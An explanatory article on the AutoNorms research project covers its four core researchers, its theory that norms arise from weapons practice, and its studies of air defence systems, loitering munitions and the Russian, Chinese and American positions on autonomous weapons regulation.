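# The AutoNorms researchers Hendrik Huelss, Anna Nadibaidze, Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Tom Watts

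## Who were the four researchers, and how was the work divided?

AutoNorms is a research project on how autonomous weapons and military artificial intelligence (AI) change what states treat as acceptable in the use of force. Ingvild Bode, a professor of international politics, leads it at the University of Southern Denmark's Center for War Studies in Odense. Hendrik Huelss, Anna Nadibaidze, Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Tom Watts formed the core of her team.

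### The subject and the project

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. It need not use AI. The project uses the term "weaponised AI" for the narrower case of AI built into a weapon's targeting functions. Armed forces have used some autonomous weapons, such as air defence systems with automated targeting, for decades. Loitering munitions are expendable uncrewed aircraft that can wait over an area, find a target by sensor and strike it. Watts dated the first of them to the 1980s in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a 2023 submission to the British Parliament.

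States have debated autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014, and since 2017 they have done so in a Group of Governmental Experts, which decides by consensus. Some states want new law against weapons that operate without meaningful human control, while others prefer not to add new restrictions. The dispute is largely about how much human control is enough, meaning people's ability to understand, question and decide on a particular use of force.

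Most scholars of international norms study public negotiations of this kind. In *Weaponised artificial intelligence and use of force norms*, her 2020 outline of the project, Bode proposed to start with practices, the patterned ways in which people design, test and operate weapons. She uses "norm" to mean a shared understanding of what behaviour is appropriate, whether or not anyone has written it into law. Norms can be bad, and Bode told Inge Ruigrok, a writer for the European Research Council, that people once regarded slavery as normal (Ruigrok, 2026, *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*). The project aimed to find out whether the handling of weapons produces such understandings before diplomats discuss them, and how this affects the international order.

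The Council, which funds research for the European Union, supported the work with a Starting Grant of €1,499,759 from its 2019 call. Bode planned to follow practices in four contexts:

- The military context covers doctrine and the development and use of the weapons.
- The transnational political context takes in the CCW, the UN General Assembly's First Committee and groups such as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.
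- The dual-use context concerns civilian technology that may pass into weapons, such as the software of self-driving cars, and the resistance this can meet. Bode's example was the backlash among Google employees against the company's part in Project Maven, which the Pentagon financed.
- The popular imagination context consists of fiction, films and media images that shape what people expect of intelligent machines.

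She wanted evidence from interviews, observation, image analysis, surveys of public attitudes and a database of weapon systems. Secrecy limited some of this. Ruigrok reported that the team could not watch Russian or Chinese military exercises and relied instead on UN meetings, informal conversations with officials, manufacturers' brochures and other open sources.

The plan named four countries: China, Japan, Russia and the United States. Bode chose them because they had invested most in weaponised AI or had the most developed AI and robotics industries. The team's report for the period up to January 2025 added France and India. That report is on the *Transforming Norms Research through Practices* page of CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. Ruigrok's article of April 2026 lists only the original four.

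Official pages also differ on when the project ended. It began in August 2020, and Bode planned it to run until 2025. The Center for War Studies' *Anna Nadibaidze* profile says it ended in July 2025, but the University of Southern Denmark's research portal gives 31 July 2026. A one-year extension would explain the difference, though the portal's entry does not mention one. In a biographical note in April 2026, Ruigrok still described Bode as leading the project, which fits the later date but is weak evidence for it.

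### Four careers

Two of the four had links to the University of Kent, where Bode was a lecturer before she took the grant to Denmark. Huelss was a postdoctoral researcher at Kent from 2016 to 2020. He had studied political science at Potsdam and European politics at the London School of Economics. He has a doctorate from Copenhagen and an MBA in sustainability management from Leuphana University. In 2017 he published an article on what happens to norms after decision-makers adopt them. In 2018, two years before AutoNorms began, he and Bode wrote about autonomous weapons and changing norms.

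Huelss was senior researcher on the project from August 2020 to July 2023, according to the Center for War Studies' *Hendrik Huelss* profile, and has kept an affiliation with it since. He studies the place of technology in politics and leans towards theories that treat knowledge and expertise as means of governing. *Map of Practices* (Nadibaidze, 2025), a report that Nadibaidze prepared with Bode in September 2025, still listed him as assistant professor in Odense. He was associate professor there by January 2026, when the team published *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (AutoPractices Project, 2026). Both documents come from AutoPractices, a smaller follow-up to AutoNorms that ran from June 2024 to December 2025 and drew up practical advice for people who develop and use military AI. All four researchers were on its team.

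Nadibaidze was the project's doctoral student. She completed a first degree in political science and history at McGill University in 2015 and a master's in international relations at the London School of Economics in 2016. She joined AutoNorms as a researcher in August 2020, and her doctoral project ran within it from March 2021 to February 2024. She studied why states pursue AI, using Russia as her case, and received her PhD from the University of Southern Denmark in 2024. Her later work has moved towards decision-support systems, software that analyses data and offers military personnel assessments or options, such as possible targets.

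Since August 2025 she has held a postdoctoral position on HuMach, another of Bode's projects, which is due to run until July 2028. The Independent Research Fund Denmark has funded HuMach since August 2024. Its subject, how people and machines share agency in military decisions, is narrower than that of AutoNorms, which was how norms arise. The team is studying how working with AI affects people's room to deliberate in war, and what rules this calls for. It draws its cases from the "responsible AI" policies of some Western states, according to the Center for War Studies' page *HuMach. Human-Machine Interaction* (2024). Huelss also takes part, as do outside collaborators including Denise Garcia of Northeastern University and Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

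The Balsillie School of International Affairs in Canada appointed Nadibaidze a visiting scholar for September to November 2026. Her planned project there is a preliminary framework for assessing the risks of AI in military targeting decisions, according to the school's *Anna Nadibaidze* page.

Qiao-Franco had previously studied Asia. She earned her bachelor's and master's degrees at Fudan University in Shanghai and her doctorate at the University of Melbourne, and wrote a book, published in 2023, on how the United Nations and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) work together against human trafficking. After working on AutoNorms as a postdoctoral researcher, she became an assistant professor of international relations at Radboud University in Nijmegen. She had moved by 2023, when the Asser Institute's *DILEMA 2023 conference materials* (2023) listed her at Radboud on a joint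 paper with Bode and Nadibaidze about images of military AI.

Qiao-Franco kept a connection to AutoNorms as an honorary senior researcher, according to her Radboud University profile, *Dr G. Qiao-Franco (Guangyu)*. The profile also describes her newer work. She now leads a Dutch government-funded project on how China controls exports of technology with both civilian and military uses, and she studies what countries of the Global South contribute to rules on military AI.

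Watts specialises in American foreign policy. He took his first degree at Portsmouth and his master's and doctorate at Kent. His doctoral thesis dealt with the Obama administration's military response to al-Qaeda's affiliates in Africa and the Middle East. Bode supervised it, as the University of Southern Denmark's *PhD (supervised to completion)* entry confirms. He submitted the thesis in September 2018, then began teaching at Royal Holloway, University of London, before receiving the degree in January 2019.

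Watts spent less time on AutoNorms than the others. He told Parliament he was an associate researcher from September 2020 to September 2022, though a Techne news item, *Tom Watts gives a lecture on the past present and future*, gives the end date as October 2022. He may have had another affiliation in those years, since *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems in 2050* (Watts and Bode, 2021) lists him at the University of Hertfordshire. In November 2022 he returned to Royal Holloway on a three-year fellowship from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. His project examined how great-power rivalry has affected American "remote warfare" (the use of drones, special forces and partners in place of large armies), and it included military AI.

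### Royal Holloway's part

Royal Holloway's name appears on some of the work that came out of AutoNorms because Watts kept writing with Bode during his fellowship, but the records suggest that the college was not a partner in the project. CORDIS lists a single host institution, in Odense. In 2020 Bode named one collaboration partner, a Japanese centre for disarmament and non-proliferation, though her wording left room for others. Royal Holloway's own profile of Watts describes AutoNorms as a project of the University of Southern Denmark.

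The closest thing to an institutional tie between Royal Holloway and AutoNorms is a 2023 report on loitering munitions by Bode and Watts, which Royal Holloway's Centre for International Security published jointly with the Center for War Studies. The college's announcement, *Dr Tom Watts publishes new report on loitering munitions* (2023), presents the report as support for the Leverhulme fellowship project and does not mention AutoNorms. Royal Holloway employed Watts before and after his AutoNorms post, but it appears never to have been a formal partner of AutoNorms.

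Watts's fellowship ended on 31 October 2025, and he then returned to Odense. His biography in the AutoPractices Project's January 2026 report describes him as a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for War Studies, formerly of Royal Holloway. The team list at the front of the same report has him taking part "in his personal capacity", the wording used in September 2025, when he was still at Royal Holloway. The biography is probably more up to date, since it mentions the fellowship in the past tense.

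### Who worked on what

Bode's 2020 plan set out countries, contexts and methods, and included four permanent members, but did not assign the work to named people. The university's portal now lists six members, including Bode and Qiaochu Zhang. Zhang, a China specialist with a 2024 doctorate from Manchester, joined later as a postdoctoral researcher and has since become a fellow of the European University Institute in Florence.

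The division of work therefore has to be inferred from two kinds of evidence. Profiles and project records describe what each person studies. The publication list on CORDIS shows whose names are on each publication, which is a fair guide to who did the work but does not prove that anyone was in charge of a country. The table keeps the two kinds of evidence separate. Its last column draws mainly on the CORDIS list and leaves out the two articles that all five wrote together.

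| Country or theme | Stated in a profile or project record | Suggested by authorship |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Nadibaidze (case study of her doctorate) | Nadibaidze |
| China | Qiao-Franco and Zhang (research interests) | Qiao-Franco, with Bode and others |
| United States | Watts (research focus) | Watts with Bode; Huelss; Nadibaidze |
| Japan, India, France | Nobody by name | Bode, Huelss, Nadibaidze and Watts jointly |
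| European Union | Nobody by name | Huelss with Bode |
| Theory of norms | Huelss (research interest) | Bode, alone and with Huelss |
| Air defence systems and loitering munitions | Watts, with Bode | Watts with Bode |
| Films and video games | Watts, with Bode (films) | Watts with Bode (films); Qiao-Franco with Paolo Franco (games) |
| Decision-support systems | Nobody by name | Nadibaidze with Bode and Zhang |

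Only the work on Russia can be traced to a defined assignment. Nadibaidze's doctorate was part of AutoNorms and had Russia as its case, and she wrote most of the Russian studies alone. Qiao-Franco's role in covering China is nearly as clear. Her name is on the articles about Chinese AI ethics and about how the Chinese armed forces see the relation between people and machines, and her Leiden Asia Centre profile, *Guangyu Qiao-Franco*, lists Chinese foreign policy and military AI among her interests. Zhang arrived after Qiao-Franco moved to Nijmegen, which looks like a handover, but that is a guess from the dates.

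Watts, Huelss and Nadibaidze all wrote about the United States. Watts studied the American position on regulation and its connection with the *Terminator* films, while Huelss wrote about how the American armed forces use AI to see the battlefield. Nadibaidze and Nicolò Miotto compared American and Russian ideas about AI and nuclear stability in an article, and she later studied the language of American defence start-ups.

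The researchers also differed in whom they wrote with. Bode co-wrote everything by Watts on the CORDIS list. Watts told Parliament that he also compiled catalogues of air defence systems and loitering munitions for their two reports on weapons. These catalogues came closest to the database in the original plan. Huelss also wrote mainly with Bode, but published one article alone. Nadibaidze wrote about half of her publications on the list alone. Qiao-Franco often wrote with people outside the team, which may reflect her early move to another university.

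Japan, India and France are the hardest countries to assign to a particular researcher. Japan was in the plan from the start, and Bode had worked at the United Nations University in Tokyo, but the CORDIS list contains no separate study of any of the three. They are covered together, along with the United States, in a survey of AI narratives, the recurring stories about intelligent machines that shape what people expect of them. Bode, Huelss, Nadibaidze and Watts wrote it together. India may have been a late addition. When Nadibaidze presented the research in April 2023, the title named only France, Japan and the United States, but the title of her June talk included India. The June title was in French, but this does not make her the team's specialist on France. The safest reading is that the four co-authors covered these countries jointly and that no member of the core team specialized in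 any one of them.

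## How can building and using weapons create norms?

Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, set out the theory behind AutoNorms: states can create norms by developing and using weapons, without negotiating them. The argument has four steps:

1. Designers and military planners decide which tasks a weapon will carry out and which they will leave to people. They judge the result mainly by whether it works, for example whether the weapon can react in time.
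2. Crews train and operate on that basis. As more armed forces do the same, the arrangement comes to look normal.
3. A way of working that people adopted because it was efficient becomes their idea of what is proper.
4. By the time diplomats debate how much human control to require, existing weapons have already given "control" a practical meaning.

Bode and Huelss distinguish procedural norms, which are standards of what works, from fundamental norms, which are standards of what is morally right. They think procedural norms can change fundamental ones in two ways. Routine can determine what a principle that most people accept, such as human control, means, or it can produce a rival standard that eventually prevails. Their argument builds partly on Huelss's 2017 article, and in 2020 he published an article of his own on how the interaction of people and machines affects norms.

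Constructivists, who study how shared ideas shape what states do, have instead traced the norms on nuclear weapons to long periods of deliberation and negotiation. Much of the legal research on autonomous weapons is about whether they comply with existing law. Bode and Huelss object that both approaches miss standards that form among developers and armed forces, out of public view.

Bode and Huelss (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, separated norms from law more sharply. States make treaties deliberately, and customary law requires a general practice that states accept as law. A way of using weapons may create neither kind of law and still change what governments expect of each other. Their main example is the armed drone. No treaty bans drones as a category, and access to them seems to have made targeted killing acceptable to some states. Those states also defended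 the strikes with new readings of the law on self-defence, so the example involves public argument as well as practice.

The book's history of earlier weapons suggests that regulation can come before or after use. States regulated submarines, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons only after using them in war, but they banned blinding lasers before the lasers were fully operational. Practice probably has the most influence when a weapon has been in service long before the debate starts. This is true of autonomous weapons, since automated targeting was in use decades before the CCW debate.

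The project claims to have found such a norm. According to its summary on CORDIS, operating such weapons has produced a minimal standard of human control, under which a reduced human role in particular decisions to use force counts as normal. Much of the detailed evidence comes from two reports that Watts wrote with Bode.

### Air defence systems

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. Eleven are short-range weapons that protect ships or bases, eleven defend larger areas, and six intercept ballistic missiles. They drew on manufacturers' marketing, defence ministries, think tanks, the news media and existing databases. They recorded upgrades as well as current functions to see whether the human role had shrunk over time.

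Most of these systems have two modes. In manual mode, the operator approves each launch, which is called having a human "in the loop". In automatic mode, the system can detect a target and fire at it within preset limits, while a human "on the loop" supervises and can abort.

The catalogue's most useful information is about reaction times. In automatic mode, several of the short-range systems reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. The Russian S-400, which has a longer range, takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage up to 36 targets at once. Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can deliberate about a target so quickly. However, these figures describe the systems' capabilities, and nobody timed a crew making a decision.

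The report's evidence on operators' understanding and awareness comes from research into human performance and detailed studies of accidents. Bode and Watts found that operators often did not know how the software classified targets or where it was prone to fail. They also found that people lose track of a situation when their job changes from controlling a weapon to monitoring it. Some have too much information to handle, while others have so little to do that their attention drifts.

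Other critics of autonomous weapons have been more comfortable with air defences. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots judged that Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun seemed to remain under meaningful human control, because they work within tight limits, target munitions and allow a human override. The Dutch peace organisation PAX made a similar case in *Increasing Complexity* (2023), arguing that users know roughly where these weapons will use force, are close enough to notice changes, and can more easily understand a weapon that responds only to projectiles in the sky.

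Bode and Watts reply that limiting where a system fires and what it fires at does not enable its operator to judge a particular target. The argument from simple targets is strong for a gun that shoots down incoming shells, but weaker for a long-range system whose software must tell aircraft from missiles, as the American Patriot's had to in Iraq.

### The Patriot accidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in late March and an American F-18 on 2 April, killing three aircrew. Between the two accidents, a Patriot locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the battery and destroyed it. The two fatal errors made up 18 per cent of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign.

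A Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air. Its software classifies them by features such as flight path and point of origin, then shows them to two operators as symbols on a screen. The US Army used the system in automatic mode because ballistic missiles leave little time to react. Bode and Watts reconstructed the loss of the Tornado mainly from official inquiries and the work of John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with long experience of the Patriot.

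The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Its criteria were based on the many such missiles available worldwide, though they could have been based on the known threat from Iraq. The Patriot then sent an electronic query to check whether the object was friendly, but got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and the officer who made the decision was a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training.

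The Army already knew about both technical weaknesses. Electronic identification of friendly aircraft had performed badly in many exercises. The Army treated misclassification as a software fault that it would soon fix and did not warn its crews properly. It had also become so confident in automatic mode that it cut training and put less experienced people at the controls.

A human therefore took the final decision, and had a minute to do so, compared with the six seconds that a short-range system allows. The crew was short of time, but it also lacked the information and expertise to recognise that the classification might be wrong. The British inquiry listed other causes, including the state of the Tornado's own identification equipment, so the relation between crew and machine only partly explains what happened.

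In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. They believed that the airliner was a fighter descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis system correctly showed it climbing. The Patriot crew had made the opposite mistake by trusting their system too much. Bode and Watts conclude that operators have to strike a balance that is nearly impossible under pressure. This is plausible but hard to disprove, because it can explain both kinds of mistake. Bode and Watts also studied only failures, which can show how control breaks down but not how often.

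Showing that the accidents reflect a norm also requires evidence that states regard the operator's reduced role as acceptable. Bode and Watts point to a 1987 US law that forbids ballistic missile defences to use lethal fire without an "affirmative human decision". The law did not define the phrase, and Hawley thought that in practice it could mean little more than having a "warm body" at the controls. Bode and Watts add that states kept automating their air defences after the accidents without reconsidering the human role.

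The US Army did respond to the events of 2003, however, calling the rate of friendly fire unacceptable. Under new rules, Patriot crews had to get specific authorisation from the Air Force before they fired, which Hawley said "took Patriot out of the fight" against fast ballistic missiles. The Army also made training slightly longer but did not change it much. Bode and Watts regard these changes as tactical adjustments. The changes could equally be signs that the Army did not fully accept the reduced role, which would make the norm less settled than the theory suggests.

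### Loitering munitions

*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) extended the research to weapons that move around and can attack people. It covers 24 loitering munitions made in ten states and acquired by at least 16. A companion publication, *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023), contains the entries. Bode and Watts preferred material from manufacturers and defence ministries, then added news reports, earlier catalogues and social media. Qiao-Franco and Nadibaidze helped with the Chinese and Russian sources. The report also has case studies of the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

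Manufacturers advertise most of these weapons as having a human in the loop, who must approve a strike and can often call it off. Bode and Watts therefore do not classify most of them as autonomous weapons. The usual exception is the Israeli Harpy, which dates from the 1980s and can find and attack radars without further approval, although it is unclear whether any armed force has used it that way. All 24 weapons appeared to have some automated navigation, but the researchers found references to AI only for Turkey's Kargu-2 and Russia's Lancet-3.

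Their main concern about awareness is the gap between launch and strike. The models designed to attack people or armoured vehicles can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres, so conditions on the ground may change before they attack. Fourteen of the 24 can carry warheads for use against people, and manufacturers advertise 18 for urban areas, where it is harder to predict who will be present.

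Bode and Watts warn that operators under stress may accept suggested targets that they cannot properly assess. Operators could also run short of time if one person has to supervise many weapons at once. The Polish manufacturer WB Group claims that a single operator can control up to ten of its Warmate munitions in a coordinated attack. The evidence for these concerns comes largely from the weapons' designs and earlier research into automation, so it is weaker than the evidence from the inquiries into the Patriot accidents.

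Human control has not declined with every new generation of weapons. In the late 1990s, the Harpy's manufacturer began developing the Harop, which has a camera and a data link that let an operator choose a target, watch the approach and abort the attack. Operators therefore have more control over a Harop than over a Harpy. Bode and Watts worry instead about the wider range of targets, and about built-in capabilities that armed forces might later use without human approval. They also describe human approval as an accepted principle that states should affirm and strengthen. If they are right, practice can create protective norms as well as harmful ones.

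### How far does the evidence support the theory?

In April 2023 Watts told a House of Lords committee that this research has a basic limit, because open sources can show how a weapon could use autonomy but seldom prove how anyone has used it. Outsiders generally cannot verify the operator's role in a strike, so they cannot tell whether the weapon was acting autonomously. He warned that this ambiguity could lead people to misunderstand British policy. Britain had ordered the American Switchblade 300, and officials of its manufacturer said that the technology for fully autonomous missions largely existed, so commentators might speculate about an upgrade. There is similar uncertainty about the Kargu-2. A UN panel suggested in 2021 that forces in Libya had programmed these munitions to attack without a data connection to an operator, but the manufacturer disputes this.

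Both reports include similar warnings that the researchers did not know the rules under which armed forces operated the weapons, and that some of the sources had reasons to mislead. Bode and Watts note that manufacturers may exaggerate autonomy to attract buyers and play it down before the United Nations.

The team has tried to work around the problem. Bode and Watts present their catalogue entries as indicative, not definite. Bode told Ruigrok that the researchers also study comparable civilian systems, for which technical documents are easier to find. She added that serious accidents tend to make armed forces more open. Watts asked the British government to publish more about how people work with such weapons. He suggested following the example of the United States, which gave the Group of Governmental Experts a presentation on C-RAM, a system that defends bases against rockets, artillery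 and mortars.

These methods have produced good evidence about what the weapons can do and about a few serious failures, but much less about routine operation, which is where norms form according to the theory.

The United States draws a more favourable conclusion from existing air defences. Its delegation told the expert group that states had used autonomous functions in weapons for decades, and the C-RAM presentation explained how operators and machines share the work. According to CORDIS, some states present existing systems as "best practices", while others ignore them or say the debate does not concern these systems because they have human operators.

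The team answers that an operator's presence does not guarantee a real choice. Bode told Ruigrok that supervisors may have as little as ten seconds to accept or reject a target, which is hardly enough to check it independently. But the American position helps the team's case in one respect, because a government that holds up current practice as a model is openly calling it appropriate, and that is better evidence of a norm than the practice alone.

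In a 2023 article, Bode and Huelss extended their interest in informal rule-making to the European Union, arguing that it shapes military AI through its choice of experts and its rules for civilian AI. Civilian rules can matter because armed forces adapt civilian technology. Discussing China with Ruigrok, Bode said that a system built to comply with civilian regulation already carries some constraints when an army adopts it. She left open whether this happens in China.

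### Practical proposals

Most of the recommendations in the two weapons reports are for states to make law. Bode and Watts wanted a treaty to set three conditions for human control in air defence. Operators would have to understand how the system selects targets and where it fails, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's output, for example by checking it against other intelligence. Bode and Watts also criticised Patriot training as too mechanical and favoured simulations of the situations in which judgment matters.

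For loitering munitions, Bode and Watts proposed that a person should continue to assess each target directly and in real time. Designers would have to keep machine learning and other unpredictable AI out of targeting, and could not program weapons to target people. Armed forces would have to limit how long the weapons operate and over how large an area, and could not let them function autonomously in populated areas. Governments would publish more about operators' training.

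The team later paid more attention to the years before a weapon enters service. Bode, Nadibaidze, Watts and Zhang wrote a 2025 paper on human agency across a system's whole lifecycle, and the AutoPractices toolkit offers practical guidance on the same subject. Bode explained to Ruigrok that designers largely determine whether users can see the basis for an AI system's output and challenge it. She said designers need to deal with these questions during development and testing because there are limits to what anyone can change once the system is in use.

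Armed forces would have to build human control into their doctrine and training, and industry would have to build it into its standards. Bode still hopes for binding international law, but she told Ruigrok that even a treaty would need such practices to take effect. This follows from the theory, since people who create norms through routine could also improve them that way. However, a toolkit is not binding, and a crew can question a target only if its commanders allow the time.

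## What explains the positions of Russia, China and the United States?

Russia opposes any new international rules on autonomous weapons. China supports a ban, but only on a very narrow class of them. The United States rejects binding rules and offers its own review procedures as a model. All three are developing the technology, and military interest explains most of what they have in common. The team's work is more useful for explaining why they argue so differently.

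In *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Bode, Huelss, Nadibaidze, Qiao-Franco and Watts compared the three countries' weapons programmes with what their delegations told the Group of Governmental Experts. The article describes the countries' positions as of early 2023.

### Russia

Nadibaidze's doctoral project was called "Artificial Intelligence, Practices, and Status in International Relations". Her approach was constructivist, according to the Center for War Studies, so she asked where Russia's interests come from instead of taking them as given. She argues that Russia's leaders see the country as a great power and want other great powers to recognise it as one, and that this wish guides both their pursuit of AI and their resistance to rules on autonomous weapons.

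Nadibaidze (2022), in *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, surveyed official speeches, press releases, Russian military journals, news reports and academic work, and found several practical motives, besides status, for Russia's pursuit of military AI. Russia has a very long border to patrol, some of it in the Arctic, and its armed forces were short of personnel. It also spent less on defence than the United States or China, so some Russian analysts wanted to concentrate on a few technologies that would matter in future decades.

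Besides these motives, she found that Russian leaders linked AI to national standing. They presented it as the successor to spaceflight and nuclear weapons, and Putin called it a question of Russia's place in the world. In 2021 the state issued postage stamps showing a humanoid robot, a drone, an underwater vehicle and an uncrewed ground vehicle.

The same report describes a contradiction between what officials told Russians and what they told the United Nations. In 2021 the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, announced that Russia had begun producing robots that could fight autonomously, while its diplomats maintained that autonomous weapons did not yet exist. The defence ministry's working definition included remotely controlled equipment but not munitions, which would exclude loitering munitions, whereas in the expert group Russia wanted to discuss only "fully autonomous" systems. Nadibaidze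 concludes that Russian officials were still debating the matter among themselves. They may also have tailored their statements to each audience, since boasting about new weapons is useful at home, while denying that autonomous weapons exist helps to keep existing ones out of a treaty.

Later in 2022 she published a closer study of Russia's diplomacy. She collected its written submissions to the CCW and listened to recordings of its delegates' speeches from 2014 to March 2022, then interpreted this material in light of how Russian leaders talk about world politics in general. Two ideas recur in it. One is multipolarity, a world with several centres of power in which no single state dominates. The other is equality, by which Russia means that it should have as much say as any other great power.

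Russia's arguments about regulation reflect both ideas. In 2018 it warned against any definition that would sort weapons into "good" and "bad" ones to suit the politics of one group of states. It accepted that people must keep control of weapons but insisted that each state should decide how. Russia had once acknowledged that meaningful human control might be a useful concept, but by 2019 it was calling such concepts subjective, and it later warned that they could politicise the talks. It also objected to rules that might hold back technology, and praised the accuracy of existing autonomous functions even though it wanted existing weapons left out of the discussion.

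Nadibaidze's main argument against a purely strategic explanation is that Russia is behind the United States and China in AI. She reasons that a government that cared only about relative power should want rules that limit the leaders. But a country that is behind may expect to catch up, or may doubt that anyone could check whether its rivals were obeying the rules, and either belief would give it a strategic reason to refuse. She is careful about causation and claims only that great-power identity guides Russia's position and makes it thinkable. Her method cannot easily separate a sincere belief about sovereignty from a convenient argument, because a delegate would use the same words for both.

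In a 2024 article she turned from diplomacy to the story the Russian leadership tells about AI. She searched the websites of the president, the government and three news agencies for the Russian term for artificial intelligence, then selected material connected with political and military leaders. She included photographs and videos, and treated pictures of robots as relevant because people so often depict AI as a humanoid machine. In the leadership's story, the state is the hero and leads Russia to the front rank in AI despite many obstacles. It presents Russia as able to compete, modernise and achieve technological sovereignty, or independence from foreign technology. Putin made this last point in November 2023 when he called foreign dominance of AI in Russia "unacceptable, dangerous, and inadmissible", as GZERO Media reported in *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"*.

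Nadibaidze uses the idea of ontological security, a state's need for a stable sense of what it is, to explain why Russia's leaders keep telling a story that does not match the country's abilities. Russia can never be certain that others recognise it as a great power, and the story offers reassurance.

The full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 cast doubt on the story. Bode and colleagues noted that the Russian army struggled to operate drones effectively and that observers saw minimal use of AI. Officials kept making large claims about AI even so. In September 2022 the defence ministry announced a new AI department, whose head said that almost all "high-precision" Russian weapon models contained AI. The war also weakened Russia's argument that such weapons spare civilians. In July 2022 Russia said it had hit a meeting of Ukrainian military officials in Vinnytsia with high-precision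 missiles, but the attack struck a residential area and killed more than 20 civilians.

Sanctions and the departure of computer specialists widened the gap between Russia's ambition and its ability. Russia relied heavily on foreign semiconductors before then and still does. In November 2025, Putin announced an "AI headquarters" to speed up domestic development. Sokolov, in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, puts that development years behind the West's.

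But Sokolov also describes Russia mass-producing crude automated weapons from smuggled components. CNAS (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, found that combat in Ukraine had pushed Russian research towards using AI to improve drones for command, communications and reconnaissance. The war has therefore discredited Russia's claim to technological sovereignty more than its claim that it can use AI militarily. The minimal use of AI that observers saw in 2022 no longer reflects Russian practice.

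### China

China told the expert group in 2018 that it wanted a ban, and it has cited the 1995 protocol that outlawed blinding lasers as a precedent. Unlike Russia, it considers existing law too weak, and it doubts in particular that states' legal reviews of their own new weapons are enough. At the same time, it is developing armed drones, ground robots and loitering munitions that need little human intervention.

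Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, found "many shades of grey" in how China understands the relation between people and weapons. China can support a ban and still develop these weapons because it defines the banned class so narrowly. Its 2018 position paper gave a lethal autonomous weapon five essential features:

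1. It carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
2. It carries out its whole task without human intervention or control.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims whatever the conditions, situation or target.
5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

The CH-901, a Chinese loitering munition, shows how much this leaves out. It can reportedly fly by itself and identify and locate targets. If it could also attack them without an operator's approval, most definitions, including the one AutoNorms uses, would treat it as an autonomous weapon. But if a weapon must have all five Chinese features to be banned, a button that lets the operator call off the attack would be enough to exempt it. Even without the button, it would fall outside the ban, because a munition that searches for tanks or radars does not attack regardless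 of target, and one whose software stays the same after launch does not evolve.

Hardly any useful weapon would meet the fourth and fifth conditions, because commanders have little reason to want a weapon that attacks anything and changes in unexpected ways. China would therefore give up almost nothing by accepting the ban. Bode and colleagues add that the focus on full autonomy leaves out less autonomous weapons that may still be a problem.

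They find that China's motive is mainly geopolitical, since a ban could help to restrain the United States. In its statements, China mentions ethical dangers such as indiscriminate force, but focuses on the risk that more advanced states could use autonomous weapons to "start a war or pursue hegemony". Many Chinese analysts saw the United States as the leader in this field after its quick defeat of Iraq in 1991 and its later drone strikes in the Middle East.

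One problem with that explanation is that a ban narrow enough to allow China's weapons would also allow most American ones, so it would do little to hold the United States back. China's position may be more useful as diplomacy, because it lets China side with the many states that want a treaty while barely restricting its own programmes. Consistent with this, the team saw no sign in the meeting room that the Chinese delegation felt any urgency about a binding agreement, and China had not published any domestic law against developing such weapons.

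Restraint could also come from civilian policy. Between 2019 and 2020, China issued principles for responsible AI, a white paper on standards, and guidelines for developing those standards, all partly intended to keep AI under human control. In 2023 the team left open whether these policies would also restrain the armed forces. Qiao-Franco's newer project on Chinese export controls also deals with the line between civilian and military technology. Her work on the Global South is relevant to the team's proposal for making rules without the great powers.

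### The United States

American diplomats were at first fairly open to discussing autonomous weapons. A 2012 Defense Department directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but did not ban the weapons. In the early CCW meetings, the United States recommended national weapons reviews of this kind to other states. In 2018 it explained that "appropriate" was a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every situation. Bode and colleagues see this as an effort to influence the global debate without restricting American weapons development.

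They connect a later change in the American tone with the Third Offset Strategy, which Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel outlined in November 2014. The strategy aimed to keep the American military ahead of China and Russia through autonomous systems, robotics and AI, with help from Silicon Valley. As this rivalry grew, American delegations spoke less about the risks of autonomous weapons and more about their benefits. They argued that greater accuracy would protect civilians and help armed forces obey the law, so states should encourage such innovation instead of trying to "stigmatize or ban" it.

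Watts and Bode connected these arguments with the *Terminator* films in an article published in September 2023. In the first film, released in 1984, an intelligent system called Skynet starts a nuclear war. It later sends a cyborg back in time to kill the mother of the future leader of the human resistance, as Watts recounts in *The Terminator at 40*. In the second film, from 1991, the resistance has reprogrammed a machine of the same type to protect that leader, John Connor, as a boy, and it obeys his orders.

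Watts and Bode noticed that these films also contain hopeful stories, although people usually assume that the films help the campaign against autonomous weapons. American officials have complained that they do. New Paradigms Forum's *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons*, a 2020 paper in a State Department series, described policy debates as struggling through endless *Terminator* clichés. Watts and Bode first identified the stories about intelligent machines in the two films, then looked for them in the papers that the United States submitted to the CCW between 2014 and 2022.

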